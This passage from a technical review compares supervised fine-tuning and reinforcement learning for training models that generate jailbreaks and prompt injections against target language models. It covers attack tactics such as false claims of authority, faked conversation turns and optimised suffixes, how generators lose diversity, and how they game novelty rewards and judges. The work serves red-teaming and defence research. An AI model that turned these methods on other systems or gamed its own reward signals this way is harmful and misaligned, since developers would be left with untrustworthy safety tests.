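| 0.1 | 91.7 | 95.7 |

With the stronger penalty, the generator still writes A five times as often as C, although A no longer works. With the weaker penalty, the seeds make little difference to the ideal result. Fixing known failures before RL can therefore remove much of the skew, but the generator still has to find C, which makes up only one in 2,000 of its inputs after SFT.

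### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

The best-known evidence on how each method generalises comes from puzzles and navigation. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game where it had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a second task, the model followed a route using compass directions and then had to use left and right instead.

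RL and further SFT started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation. With the new card values, RL raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.0%, and further SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In the text version of the navigation task, RL raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, and further SFT lowered it to 1.3%.

These results don't support dropping SFT altogether. When Chu and colleagues tried RL on the card game without SFT, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers that a program couldn't score. When they started RL from a model that had gone through too much SFT, it kept applying the old card values and RL couldn't restore its performance on the new ones, so even a long RL stage may not repair excessive SFT.

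Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of the failure to the training data. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. A model trained to answer with the words up, down, left and right kept using them when the instructions asked for numbers. The team also gave it a test that asked for numbers but accepted only the old words, and it did about as well as on the original puzzle. The model could still solve the puzzle, but it had learned to ignore a part of the instructions that never changed during training.

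Replacing the four words with random ones in each training example largely fixed this. Adding written reasoning to the examples helped with harder puzzles, and the combination matched or beat RL. But the reasoning came from a model the team had first trained with RL on each task, so their SFT partly imitated the results of RL.

The amount of data may also explain some of RL's advantage. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that SFT generalised as well as RL when both had the same budget of sampled attempts, and better when the SFT data also came from a careful mix of sources. Red-teaming recipes usually give SFT and RL very unequal budgets. For example, Jailbreak-R1 had 2,000 seeds for SFT, while one pass through its RL goals takes 36,000 attempts.

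*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities rather than whether it learns to generalise new ones. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that SFT before RL helps only under some conditions. It also cites work that traced some reported gains over plain SFT followed by RL to bugs in the training software. With the bugs fixed, SFT followed by RL did best.

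Lin and colleagues' point about fixed instructions probably applies to red teaming. If every seed comes with the same instruction, the generator may learn to ignore it, and a developer who later asks for a new topic or tactic may get the old ones. Varying the instructions could prevent this and takes very little effort.

The comparison of success rates is much harder to apply to red-teaming. In these tasks, a model generalises if it still gets the right answer after the rules change. A generator that used one tactic successfully on every new target would pass such a test while finding only one weakness. Lin and colleagues limit their conclusion to decision-making tasks and leave unresolved whether it holds for more open-ended writing.

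RL can also overfit when its data are fixed. Liu and colleagues trained some targets with RL on a fixed collection of attacks, and these targets quickly learned to resist almost all of them. But harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak test set still succeeded 43.2% of the time, compared with 24.0% for targets trained through self-play. Both figures are for targets that also had SFT on ordinary conversations.

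### A general-purpose generator trained without SFT

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from NVIDIA, tests whether a generator can write attacks for goals that weren't in its training. The team trained Qwen3-8B, an ordinary chat model with safety training, directly with GRPO, without a supervised stage first. They took the goals from garak, an open-source tool for testing language models, but didn't use the known attacks that come with it.

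Most of the training goals involve offensive speech, such as insults and threats. For each goal, a much larger Qwen model wrote specific examples and a list of ways to disguise the request. The team combined these into 36,220 instructions, each pairing one example with one disguise for the generator to use in an attack. An attack received a reward of 1 if it succeeded, 0 if it failed and −0.2 if the output was badly formatted. A language model judged success using a list of yes-or-no questions about the target's reply.

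Most of the held-out goals concern code, such as getting the target to write malware or import software packages that don't exist. The team measured success on these goals with garak's detection programs, which they had kept out of training.

| Generator | Success on training goals (%) | Success on held-out goals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 33.89 | 20.87 |
| Best version after RL | 85 | 29.35 |

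The team chose the best version using the training goals. Another version, trained against Qwen3-8B as the target, reached 37.8% on the held-out goals.

RL raised the success rate by 51 percentage points on the training goals and 8.5 on the held-out ones. Overfitting can't explain the whole difference, because different judges scored the two sets. On some held-out goals, both the trained and untrained generators scored zero because the instructions no longer matched what the detection program checked for. The effect of training length is clearer evidence of overfitting. Success on the training goals was highest after three passes through the data, but on some held-out goals it peaked earlier, which the team interprets as a sign of overfitting after the first pass. A generator can apparently overfit to familiar goals without imitating known attacks.

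The held-out test is also easier than it may seem, because the larger model lists disguises for the new goals too. The generator therefore faces new topics but still gets suggestions about tactics. The experiment doesn't show whether the generator could discover a tactic without suggestions.

RL alone did not make the attacks more varied. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse on average than those from the best trained versions. The team therefore tried rewarding attacks that differed from a fixed set written by the untrained model. In one run, with Qwen3-8B as target and judge and a single pass through the data, this slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised it on the held-out ones. The successful attacks were also more diverse than the untrained model's.

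The same reward ruined another run, in which success on the training goals collapsed after the team added it to the settings that had worked best without it (Gemma-3-12B as target and judge, with three passes). They had given the two rewards equal weight and lacked the resources to try other weightings. Every result in the paper comes from a single run, so it's unclear how often such a collapse would happen. The reward also compares each attack only with the old ones, not with other new ones, so a generator could satisfy it by repeating a single unfamiliar attack.

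### MART: turning each round's successes into new seeds

If a fixed seed set is the problem, a developer can keep replacing it. Ge, Zhou and colleagues at Meta did this in *MART* (2023), an early method that uses only SFT. They wrote about 2,400 prompts by hand, labelled each with a topic and a style of attack, and kept about 700 for testing. The generator and the target started from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

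The generator first learned to write a prompt with the same topic and style as a given one. In each round, it wrote variations on the previous round's successful attacks, and the target answered them. A reward model scored the answers for safety. Attacks that led to unsafe answers became the generator's next training examples, each paired with the earlier attack it was based on. Safe and helpful answers became training data for the target.

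| Unsafe replies (%) | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the generator's new attacks | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |
| To the held-out human prompts | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| To prompts from Anthropic | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |

The generator did slightly better in the second round than in the first, even though the target had improved, so it was adapting. It then fell behind. The target was getting safer, as the other two rows show, but the method also limits which attacks the generator can find. Every new attack derives from an earlier success, so a kind of attack can disappear by chance. If 100 attempts of one kind each have a 2% chance of succeeding, there is a 13% chance that all of them fail, and that kind then contributes nothing to the next round. Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds, when too few attacks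 were succeeding to provide more training data. They suggest that further progress would need attacks from people or other methods.

MART also shows that a gap between the judge's ratings and people's ratings doesn't always mean the target has overfitted to the judge. On the held-out prompts, the share of replies that the reward model flagged as unsafe fell from 31.4% to 4.8%, while the share that human reviewers flagged fell only from 17.2% to 8.0%. The reward model went from flagging more replies than people did to flagging fewer, as one would expect if training had fitted the target to it. But it also flagged fewer of ChatGPT's replies than people did, by a similar margin (2.9% against 5.7%), and ChatGPT had no part in this training. The reward model may instead be missing the subtler failures that remain in safer models.

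### Outdated seeds and reused test sets

MART updates its seeds continually, but most recipes use seeds that someone else collected earlier, and the target may no longer fail on many of them. Ge and colleagues also tested attacks made with GCG, a method that adds an optimised string of odd text to the end of a request. These attacks drew the most harmful replies in the first round but stopped working after the target's first round of safety training. A generator trained on them would have learned an obsolete tactic.

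The remedy is to run every seed on the current target before SFT. With 2,000 seeds and five replies to each, that takes 10,000 queries, far fewer than a typical RL run. A variation on a seed that never works might still succeed, but the developer should know what share of the seeds never work. If most of them never work, close similarity between the trained model's outputs and the seeds is a bad sign for success as well as for novelty.

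A different problem arises when the same list is used for both training and testing, as AdvBench has been. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on it, and Tava used 26 of its requests to test one. In MTSA, Guo and colleagues selected 317 of its 520 requests as attack goals and reported success on 200. These sets overlap unless all 200 test requests came from the 203 that were not selected.

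The effect of overlap between training and test data depends on what overlaps. If the training data included finished attacks that also appear in the test, the generator can succeed by copying them. If it included only the same goals and the generator had to write its own attacks, the advantage is smaller, but the test still doesn't show how the generator would handle a new goal.

Overlap with the target's training data has the opposite effect, making a generator look weaker than it is. Llama 2-Chat gave unsafe replies to under 1% of Anthropic's prompts, and Ge and colleagues suggest this was because its developers had used Anthropic's data in its safety training. Removing near-duplicates and splitting the data by category before SFT addresses overlap with the generator's training data, but a developer who doesn't know what the target was trained on also needs test goals written after that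 training ended.

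## Narrowing coverage and how it is measured

A generator may copy none of its seeds, succeed against unfamiliar targets and satisfy both the judge and human reviewers, yet still miss most of a target's weaknesses. Tests for overfitting can miss this because they are run on the attacks the generator writes, while coverage also depends on attacks it never writes, which are much harder to study.

### The missing denominator

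Nobody knows how many distinct kinds of failure the target has, so coverage cannot be calculated as a share of the total. The number of kinds the generator triggers is also uncertain, because someone has to decide when two failures are distinct, and the judge has to recognise them as failures.

The judge can limit the coverage that is measured. In *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026), which comes from ordinary software testing, an automatic check recorded a failure only when a server returned an error code, which gave totals of 9 and 14 kinds of failure. According to the paper, the true totals may be higher, since a server can return a wrong answer with a success code. A judge that recognises only harmful replies will likewise miss every other way a language model can fail.

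The Good–Turing estimate, which biologists use when counting species, helps a little with this problem. If n₁ kinds of failure have each turned up exactly once among N successes, the chance that the next success is of a new kind is about n₁/N. In the tests by Kwon and colleagues, Jailbreak-R1's roughly 75 successes formed about 75 clusters, so its next success would almost certainly have been of a new kind. The PPO-trained generator had about 940 successes in three clusters. At most two of those clusters can have had a single member, so the estimated chance is about 0.2% or less.

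This estimate only covers further attacks by the same generator. It suggests that the PPO-trained generator would have produced almost nothing new, but the target may still have had more than three weaknesses.

### Averages and cut-offs

Most developers resort to mean embedding distance, which can give the higher score to the narrower generator. Suppose two generators each write 1,000 attacks. The first produces two groups of 500 near-identical attacks, and the groups are a cosine distance of 1 apart. About half of all pairs join attacks from different groups, so the mean distance is about 0.5. The second produces 100 groups of ten near-identical attacks, and any two groups are 0.4 apart. About 99% of its pairs join different groups, but the mean is only 0.99 × 0.4, or about 0.40.

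If points form k tight groups of equal size, each at distance D from the others, the mean distance between pairs of points is about D · (1 − 1/k). Going from 10 groups to 100 raises this mean only from 0.90D to 0.99D. Beyond the first few groups, the mean therefore depends almost entirely on how far apart the groups are.

Counting clusters looks like the natural remedy, but the count depends on how close two attacks must be before they belong to the same cluster:

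| Measure | Two groups, 1 apart | 100 groups, 0.4 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Clusters, if attacks less than 0.3 apart are merged | 2 | 100 |
| Clusters, if attacks less than 0.5 apart are merged | 2 | 1 |

With the looser cut-off, the count also favours the narrower generator. A developer can choose a cut-off by having people label a sample of pairs as the same trick or different tricks, but that cut-off may not suit another embedding model.

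Embeddings also reflect much besides the way an attack works. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that two prompt injections can use the same strategy but share almost no words, and that details such as e-mail addresses and account numbers dominate the comparison. A generator can exploit this. The paper on RL-Hammer, an RL method for writing injections, reports that a generator rewarded for differences in wording or embedding earned the reward by changing the case of letters, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text in front of the same attack.

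### Counting categories

Developers can avoid choosing a cut-off by sorting successes into a fixed list of categories, but then the score depends on the list. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories a red-teaming system triggers, so as few as six successes, one in each category, could give a perfect score.

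A finer taxonomy gives a lower coverage score for the same attacks. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) labelled successful injections using a taxonomy with 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. One system they tested was a generator that Yin and colleagues had trained against progressively harder targets. Against Qwen3.6-35B, it reached all 6 classes, 21 techniques and 38 sub-techniques, so its coverage was 100%, 62% or 29%, depending on which level is counted.

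Even the lowest of these figures overstates the variety of the generator's attacks, because over 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. This is probably partly because it was instructed to use an authoritative tone. A coverage count includes any technique that appears at least once, so it can be the same for a generator that uses 21 techniques regularly and one that uses a single technique almost every time.

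*ASPIRE* (2026), a red-teaming system for AI agents, deals with this by also measuring how evenly the successes are spread. If p_k is the share of successes in category k, two common measures are

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ p_k²

Shannon entropy = −Σ p_k · log p_k

The Gini–Simpson index is the probability that two successes drawn at random belong to different categories. Entropy gives more weight to rare categories. If 90% of a generator's successes are in one category and 10% in another, the index is 0.18 and the entropy is 0.33. Spreading the last 10% over ten categories raises the index only to 0.19, but raises the entropy to 0.56. Entropy, or simply the list of categories reached, is therefore more useful to a developer who cares about rare failures.

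These measures can rank methods differently than success rate does. Damianakis and Psounis cite a comparison from *ASPIRE* in which a search that only refined what already worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored succeeded 40.0% of the time but found 81.

All the categories so far describe how people build attacks or what the attacks achieve, not the flaws in the target that make them work. For example, a fictional story and a false claim of authority count as two techniques, but both might work because the target accepts any text written in a confident tone, and one fix might stop both.

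### How the number of successes changes the ranking

A generator with more successes has more chances to reach a rare category, just as a larger seed set is less likely to miss a rare tactic. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) therefore compares methods using the same number of failures from each.

*AutoPI* shows how much this matters. The system trains nothing. It prompts an ordinary model to write an attack for each sub-technique in the taxonomy and then to revise the failures. Damianakis and Psounis compared it with several attackers, including Yin and colleagues' generator and PIMiner, which builds up a library of strategies:

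| System | Techniques reached, all successes | Techniques reached, 98 successes each |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI | 31 | 22.9 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 20.4 |
| Yin and colleagues' generator | 21 | 16.5 |

With samples of equal size, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to two and a half. With only eight successes each, PIMiner leads, because a typical PIMiner injection combines about five constructions and a typical AutoPI injection fewer than two. The comparison also favours AutoPI because its attacks come from the same taxonomy used to score them. To reduce this bias, the labelling model was given only the text of each attack, not the name of the system that wrote it. Embedding distance doesn't depend on the taxonomy, and by that measure, over all scenarios, PIMiner matched AutoPI with one embedding model and beat it with another.

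Equal samples show how varied a generator's successes are, but they aren't always the right choice. A developer with a fixed budget may care more about how many kinds of failure the generator can find, and a high success rate legitimately helps with that.

### Tava's measurements during training

In November 2026, Tava published two preprints that track the variety of a generator's attacks from one RL update to the next. The generator was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the target was Phi-4-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft. In each round, the generator had two GRPO updates with a pass-or-fail reward, and the target then learned to refuse some of the successful attacks.

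After every update, the generator wrote eight attacks for each of 26 AdvBench requests kept out of training. Tava calculated

diversity retention = Σ d_b(now) / Σ d_b(before training)

where d_b is the mean embedding distance between the attacks written for request b. A value of 0.75 means that the generator has lost a quarter of its original spread. Success rates in the table are for a single attempt per request against the original, untrained target.

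| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention after 4 rounds | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Diversity retention after 8 rounds | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Diversity retention after 12 rounds | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Success before training (%) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Success after 12 rounds (%) | 85 | 58 | 77 |

The loss of variety was uneven. In Run 2, retention reached 1.66 after the second update, so a developer who checked only early in training would have concluded that RL was increasing variety.

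Some of the fall occurred because the attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, final retention was higher, at 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. This adjustment is rough, because by the end of training most attacks in two of the runs were in the longest of the three length bands.

It is less clear whether coverage also fell. Retention also counts failed attacks, and only 20 of the 624 test attacks succeeded before training. Tava sorted the successful attacks into seven families, such as role-play and hypothetical framing, by comparing their embeddings with short descriptions. The 20 successes from before training belonged to three families. The 5,616 successes in the last three training batches belonged to at least six, and a random sample of 20 of them would cover about four on average. By this count,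 the generator reached slightly more families after training than before.

Runs 1 and 3 had almost the same retention, at 0.64 and 0.62, but different mixes of attack families. At the last update, 79% of Run 1's successes used hypothetical framing, whereas Run 3's were spread over four families, none with more than 32%. In one run, the mix of families became more even during training, but attacks within the same family grew more alike, so RL evidently removed variation inside each family. Tava didn't have people check whether the lost variation included separate weaknesses or only different phrasings of the same trick.

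### Where the loss begins

Tava's companion study compared three versions of the experiment, with one run each, to find the step in the training loop that causes the narrowing. In one version the target trained as before, in another it stayed fixed, and in the third the generator learned at half the usual rate. Success here means the share of all test attacks that worked.

| Version | Retention after 12 updates | Success after 12 updates (%) | Retention after 24 updates | Success after 24 updates (%) |
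|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target also trains | 0.89 | 50 | 0.55 | 84 |
| Target fixed | 0.50 | 61 | 0.52 | 67 |
| Half learning rate | 1.00 | 16 | 0.71 | 53 |

Training the target seems to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it. This may help explain why studies of self-play disagree, since a comparison after 12 updates would have favoured training both models, while one after 24 updates would have found almost no difference. The half-rate run had learned much less by 12 updates, which may be why it seemed to avoid the narrowing at that point.

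Tava concludes that the loss appears to begin between the judge's score and the generator's next batch of attacks. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, successful attacks were less varied than the batch they came from. Since GRPO raises the probability of successful attacks, each update should pull the generator towards this narrower group.

An attack was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks if its closest match in the previous batch had succeeded. This held even when the target stayed fixed, so the target's training can't be the cause. The advantage might come from a real weakness in the target or from a bias in the judge, and the study can't separate the two.

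Late in training, between 80% and 92% of the attacks in the two full-rate runs began with the same four words. In the run where the target also trained, attacks with the shared opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. Because of this small difference, the generator almost stopped producing the others.

The earlier reweighting formula makes this less surprising. With a KL weight of 0.005 and a difference of 0.10 in average reward between two attacks, the ideal generator multiplies the odds in favour of the better one by exp(0.10/0.005), or about 485 million. GRPO rescales rewards, so the figure isn't exact, but a KL penalty this weak could hardly have preserved the alternatives.

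A measure of wording would not have detected this narrowing, because Tava's generators reused an opening and an approach but filled in the rest with new words. Attacks on the same request shared almost no three-word sequences (3-grams). Their average distance by this measure was 0.95 out of a possible 1 in the first batch and stayed within 4% of that value throughout. In the 2022 experiment, however, the share of unique 3-grams had revealed the repetition.

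Both preprints are small studies by a single author, Tava, and use one generator, one target, one judge and one embedding model. The companion study's comparisons are especially uncertain, because two of its three versions had identical settings for the first two updates yet already differed by 0.16 in retention by then. Tava also didn't measure whether an update made a given successful attack more probable, which is the central step in the explanation. In the earlier runs, families overrepresented among successes did not reliably become more common in the next batch.

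### Separating the seeds' effect from RL's

Tava's generators had no seed set, and their instructions contained no sample attacks or strategy descriptions, so RL alone narrowed their coverage. The same happened with the AdvGRPO generators, whose results Tava set out to reproduce. These experiments can't show whether an SFT stage would have narrowed coverage further.

The comparison that would show this is the same RL run from two starting points, the base model and the SFT model. Writing C for coverage, measured before and after RL in both cases:

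- narrowing from RL = C(start) − C(start after RL), calculated for each starting point
- narrowing inherited from the seeds = C(base after RL) − C(SFT after RL)

Suppose the base model reaches 10 families of failure and the SFT model reaches 7. After RL, they reach 6 and 5 respectively. SFT seemed to reduce coverage by three families before RL, but it reduced final coverage by only one, because RL would have lost the other two anyway. A developer who compared only the base model with the finished two-stage generator would see a fall from 10 to 5 and could easily attribute the whole loss to the seeds.

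For a fair comparison, both starting points need the same reference model for the KL penalty and the same number of queries to the target, including any used to collect and check seeds. Even then, the SFT model will probably improve sooner, and variety tends to fall as success rises, so it would help to compare the two at similar success rates as well as at the end of training.

One run from each starting point won't be enough to compare them. Across four of Tava's runs in which the target also trained, retention after 12 updates had a standard deviation of 0.09. With that much variation, detecting a difference of 0.15 would take about six or seven runs from each.

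No experiment has measured how SFT on an ordinary seed set affects diversity when the RL that follows rewards only successful attacks. The closest is Guo and colleagues' comparison of Jailbreak-R1 with a version that skipped SFT. The model that had SFT ended up more diverse, the opposite of what you would expect if it had inherited a narrow range from its seed set, but RL rewarded both versions for variety.

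### What narrow attacks do to a defence

A test that leaves out attack techniques can make a target look safer than it is, because the target is only as robust as its weakest point. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. It withstood an attacker limited to one technique, faking a turn in the conversation, in only 36%. The general attacker could use that technique too, but evidently didn't use it enough.

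Developers also train target models on the attacks they collect, and if those attacks are similar, the models may learn to resist only attacks like them. To test this, He and colleagues had PISmith and RL-Hammer attack the same small agents on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

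The team trained separate copies of each agent on the two collections, using either RL or SFT. They then attacked the copies with three methods not used in training, on 40 tasks from another benchmark. The table gives the success rate of whichever method worked best.

| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks (%) | Trained on PISmith's attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 27.5 | 47.5 |
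| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL | 25.0 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 15.0 | 20.0 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the more vulnerable agent in three of the four cases. The largest difference is in the first row, which Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. If the tasks were independent, a gap of eight would have a standard error of about 4.3, so chance could just about explain it. The other three rows differ by only one or two tasks each. Zorz adds that the team chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are higher than they would be on typical tasks.

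The comparison is also between two trained agents, so it doesn't show that training on PISmith's attacks left an agent worse off than no training at all. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which Damianakis and Psounis cite, provides stronger evidence of harm. Its RL-generated attacks clustered around two templates, and adding them to a target's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

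He et al. attribute their result at least partly to repeated strategies. To test this, they had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful injection, then condensed these into a small recurring set. Another model graded how well that set explained attacks from ChatInject, one of the three methods used in the final test. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's score levelled off early, at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama, while PISmith's stagnated or drifted downward.

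The downward drift shows a flaw in the measure, because each score covered every attack collected so far, and adding attacks can't reduce coverage. The team suggests that repeated strategies may have crowded out rarer ones when the descriptions were condensed. If so, the score partly depends on how often a generator repeats itself, and it might miss a rare but useful attack.

However, a large collection isn't harmful in itself. When the team gave a generator extra reward for strategies it hadn't used before, the generator yielded 8,299 injections against Qwen3-4B, more than either rival. Agents trained on its attacks had the lowest worst-case rates in all four settings, from 2.5% to 20%. The collections also differed in size and sampling, so coverage may not explain the whole improvement.

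## Rewards for variety during reinforcement learning

He et al. got better training data by rewarding their generator for strategies it had not used before. Rewarding variety is an older idea, and three early versions of it still influence newer methods. The three teams behind them attacked models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 Turbo, so their success rates are out of date. None of these teams fine-tuned its generator on known failures before reinforcement learning, which limits what the results can show about a skewed seed set.

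### Curiosity-driven red teaming

Hong and colleagues started from GPT-2, a pre-trained model with only 137 million parameters, and also used it as the reference model. They added three terms to the usual objective:

J = E[R(y) + λ_B · B_words(x) + λ_C · B_meaning(x) − λ_E · log π(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

B_words is the negative of the self-BLEU overlap between the input x and the inputs the generator wrote earlier in training. B_meaning is the negative of the average cosine similarity between the embedding of x and those of the earlier inputs. The more an input resembles earlier ones, the lower its reward. The term with log π(x) is an entropy bonus, which is larger for inputs the generator was unlikely to write. The team set λ_B and λ_C to 1, λ_E to 0.01 and β to 0.001.

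The entropy bonus changes the reweighting formula. If r(x) stands for the success and novelty rewards together, the ideal distribution becomes

π_best(x) ∝ π_ref(x)^(β/(β + λ_E)) · exp(r(x)/(β + λ_E))

With these weights, the exponent on π_ref is 1/11. If two inputs earn the same reward and the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to write one as the other, the ideal generator is only 1.9 times as likely to write it. In theory, the bonus removes most of the reference model's influence on these odds, which changing the KL weight alone cannot do.

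On its own, the entropy bonus slightly raised success and embedding diversity and left self-BLEU diversity unchanged. One likely reason for the small effect is that entropy treats every string as a separate option, so a hundred rewordings of one trick raise it as much as a hundred different tricks. Success fell considerably when the bonus was large (λ_E = 1). The formula predicts this drop, because at that setting the reward raises the probability of an input that is certain to succeed, relative to one that is certain to fail, by a factor of only 2.7.

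The novelty rewards helped more, and all three terms together gave the most variety. Hong and colleagues compared this version with plain RL, two kinds of prompting, and an RL method that rewards variety in the target's replies. On a film-review task, the generator trained this way succeeded about as often as those trained with the other RL methods and wrote more varied inputs. It had the highest success rate against two instruction-following models, one of them the 7-billion-parameter Dolly. The generator rewarded for varied replies tended to repeat similar questions that happened to draw different answers. Neither a stronger KL penalty nor more random sampling matched the novelty rewards.

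In the best-known result, the generator found 196 inputs that drew replies flagged as toxic from Llama-2-7b-chat, a model with extensive safety training. This result is weaker than it looks, because the judge was wrong to flag at least some of those replies. The sample replies in the paper are polite. For example, the judge gave a 94% probability of toxicity to Llama's reply that a medical career isn't realistic for a language model.

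The paper contrasts this result with a pilot study in which 16 people made 100 attempts and never got a reply rated above 50%. If the generator made about 40,000 attempts, as in the other instruction-following tests, its success rate was 0.5%. At that rate, there is a 61% chance that all 100 attempts would fail, so the pilot doesn't show that people did worse than the generator.

### DiveR-CT: a threshold in place of a maximum

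Plain RL prefers a reply that the judge scores at 0.96 to one it scores at 0.83, although both may be failures worth fixing. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, therefore made harmfulness a requirement to meet and used variety as the quantity to maximise:

maximise E[D(x)] subject to E[h(y)] ≥ τ

Here h(y) is the judge's harm score for the reply and τ is the threshold. D(x) contains the novelty rewards, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty. A similar limit keeps the inputs from turning into gibberish. The training program handles the harm requirement by maximising

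E[D(x)] + λ · (E[h(y)] − τ)

and adjusting λ as it goes. The weight λ rises while the average harm score is below τ and falls once the average exceeds it.

In DiveR-CT, Zhao and colleagues also changed the novelty reward to compare each input only with its 16 nearest neighbours among the earlier ones, rather than with all of them. Suppose the generator has written 10,000 inputs and finds an unusual one whose average similarity to them is 0.1. After it repeats that input 100 times, the average over all earlier inputs has risen only to 0.11, so the generator would still be rewarded for repeating it. With the 16 nearest neighbours, the similarity reaches 1 after 16 copies, and the reward for novelty in meaning falls to its minimum.

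The generator started as a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, and the target was a frozen copy of it. Each run used 512,000 queries, and the team repeated each run three times. They also changed the weight on harmfulness in the curiosity method so that they could compare the two at similar success rates:

| Method | Success (%) | Word diversity (self-BLEU, inverted) | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score |
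|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RL | 88.5 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity | 86.8 | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, τ = 0.9 | 86.9 | 0.746 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, lower harm weight | 69.2 | 0.802 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, τ = 0.7 | 68.6 | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity, lowest harm weight | 44.4 | 0.829 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, τ = 0.5 | 48.5 | 0.843 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

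The Vendi score, computed here from the attacks' embeddings, estimates how many effectively different attacks a set contains. At the highest success rates, DiveR-CT's Vendi score is 45% higher than the curiosity method's, while its mean embedding distance is only 5% higher. Both methods produced far more variety than plain RL, which kept only a handful of distinct attacks.

The threshold accounts for only part of DiveR-CT's lead. Adding the nearest-neighbour reward to the curiosity method raised its Vendi score from 0.083 to 0.102 at a success rate of 48.1%, closing almost half the gap to DiveR-CT's 0.128.

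The threshold also works differently from how the argument for it suggests. It applies to the average score, so a generator can meet a threshold of 0.7 by scoring 1 on 70% of attempts and 0 on the rest. The success rates in the table suggest that roughly this happened, since they are all within about three percentage points of the threshold. If every attack had scored 0.7, all of them would have counted as successes. Scores seem to have stayed below the maximum more because some inputs failed than because the target's failures were milder.

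For any fixed λ, the DiveR-CT objective is a weighted sum of harm and variety, like the curiosity objective. In practice, DiveR-CT has the advantage of finding the weight automatically during training. This also reduces the pressure to exploit the judge. When Zhao and colleagues rescored the attacks with a second classifier, plain RL's success rate fell sharply, and DiveR-CT kept more of its successes than the curiosity method at each level.

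### Choosing the goals outside the generator

Beutel and colleagues handled part of the problem before RL. A language model wrote thousands of attack goals, each with a yes-or-no rule for judging success. For prompt injections, it invented the goals from a few examples. For jailbreaks, it converted human attacks from an Anthropic dataset into goals and rules. Those attacks rarely worked as written, but they could still supply goals, because a goal only has to describe what an attack should achieve.

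Write p(g) for the share of attempts that the developer assigns to goal g. The generator's overall distribution is then

π(x) = Σ p(g) · π(x | g)

with the sum taken over all goals. RL can change π(x | g), the attacks written for a given goal, but not p(g). Suppose there are 100 equally common goals and only one is easy. A generator with a single general instruction could earn the most by attacking only the easy one. With assigned goals, 99% of its attempts still go to the others, and an attack on the easy goal earns nothing there if the judge checks the assigned goal.

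This protects the variety of goals, but a generator can still use the same trick for all of them. Beutel and colleagues saw theirs request satirical opinion pieces on one harmful subject after another. They therefore had the generator write several attacks in a row for each goal, with the earlier attacks and their results in view, and rewarded differences in style. The full reward is a product:

R = R_success × R_example × R_style × R_length

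R_example is higher when the first attack in a sequence stays close to a sample attack for its goal. The samples differ from one another, so staying near them keeps attacks on different goals apart. R_length penalises long attacks, because the generator could otherwise earn variety by adding arbitrary text. R_style applies from the second attack onward and, before some rescaling, equals

1 − max over earlier attacks x′ of cos(s(x), s(x′))

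where s(x) is the embedding of x after the program removes the directions that the goals in the batch span. What remains should mostly reflect style. The comparison covers only earlier attacks in the same sequence, so a generator could use the same five styles in the same order for every goal without losing reward.

The generator started as a model about the size of GPT-3.5, trained to follow instructions but without safety training, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. The jailbreak test included plain RL and curiosity as baselines, with three training runs for each RL method:

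| Method | Success by general judge (%) | Assigned goal met (%) | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 1 | – | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain RL | 96 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity | 69 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
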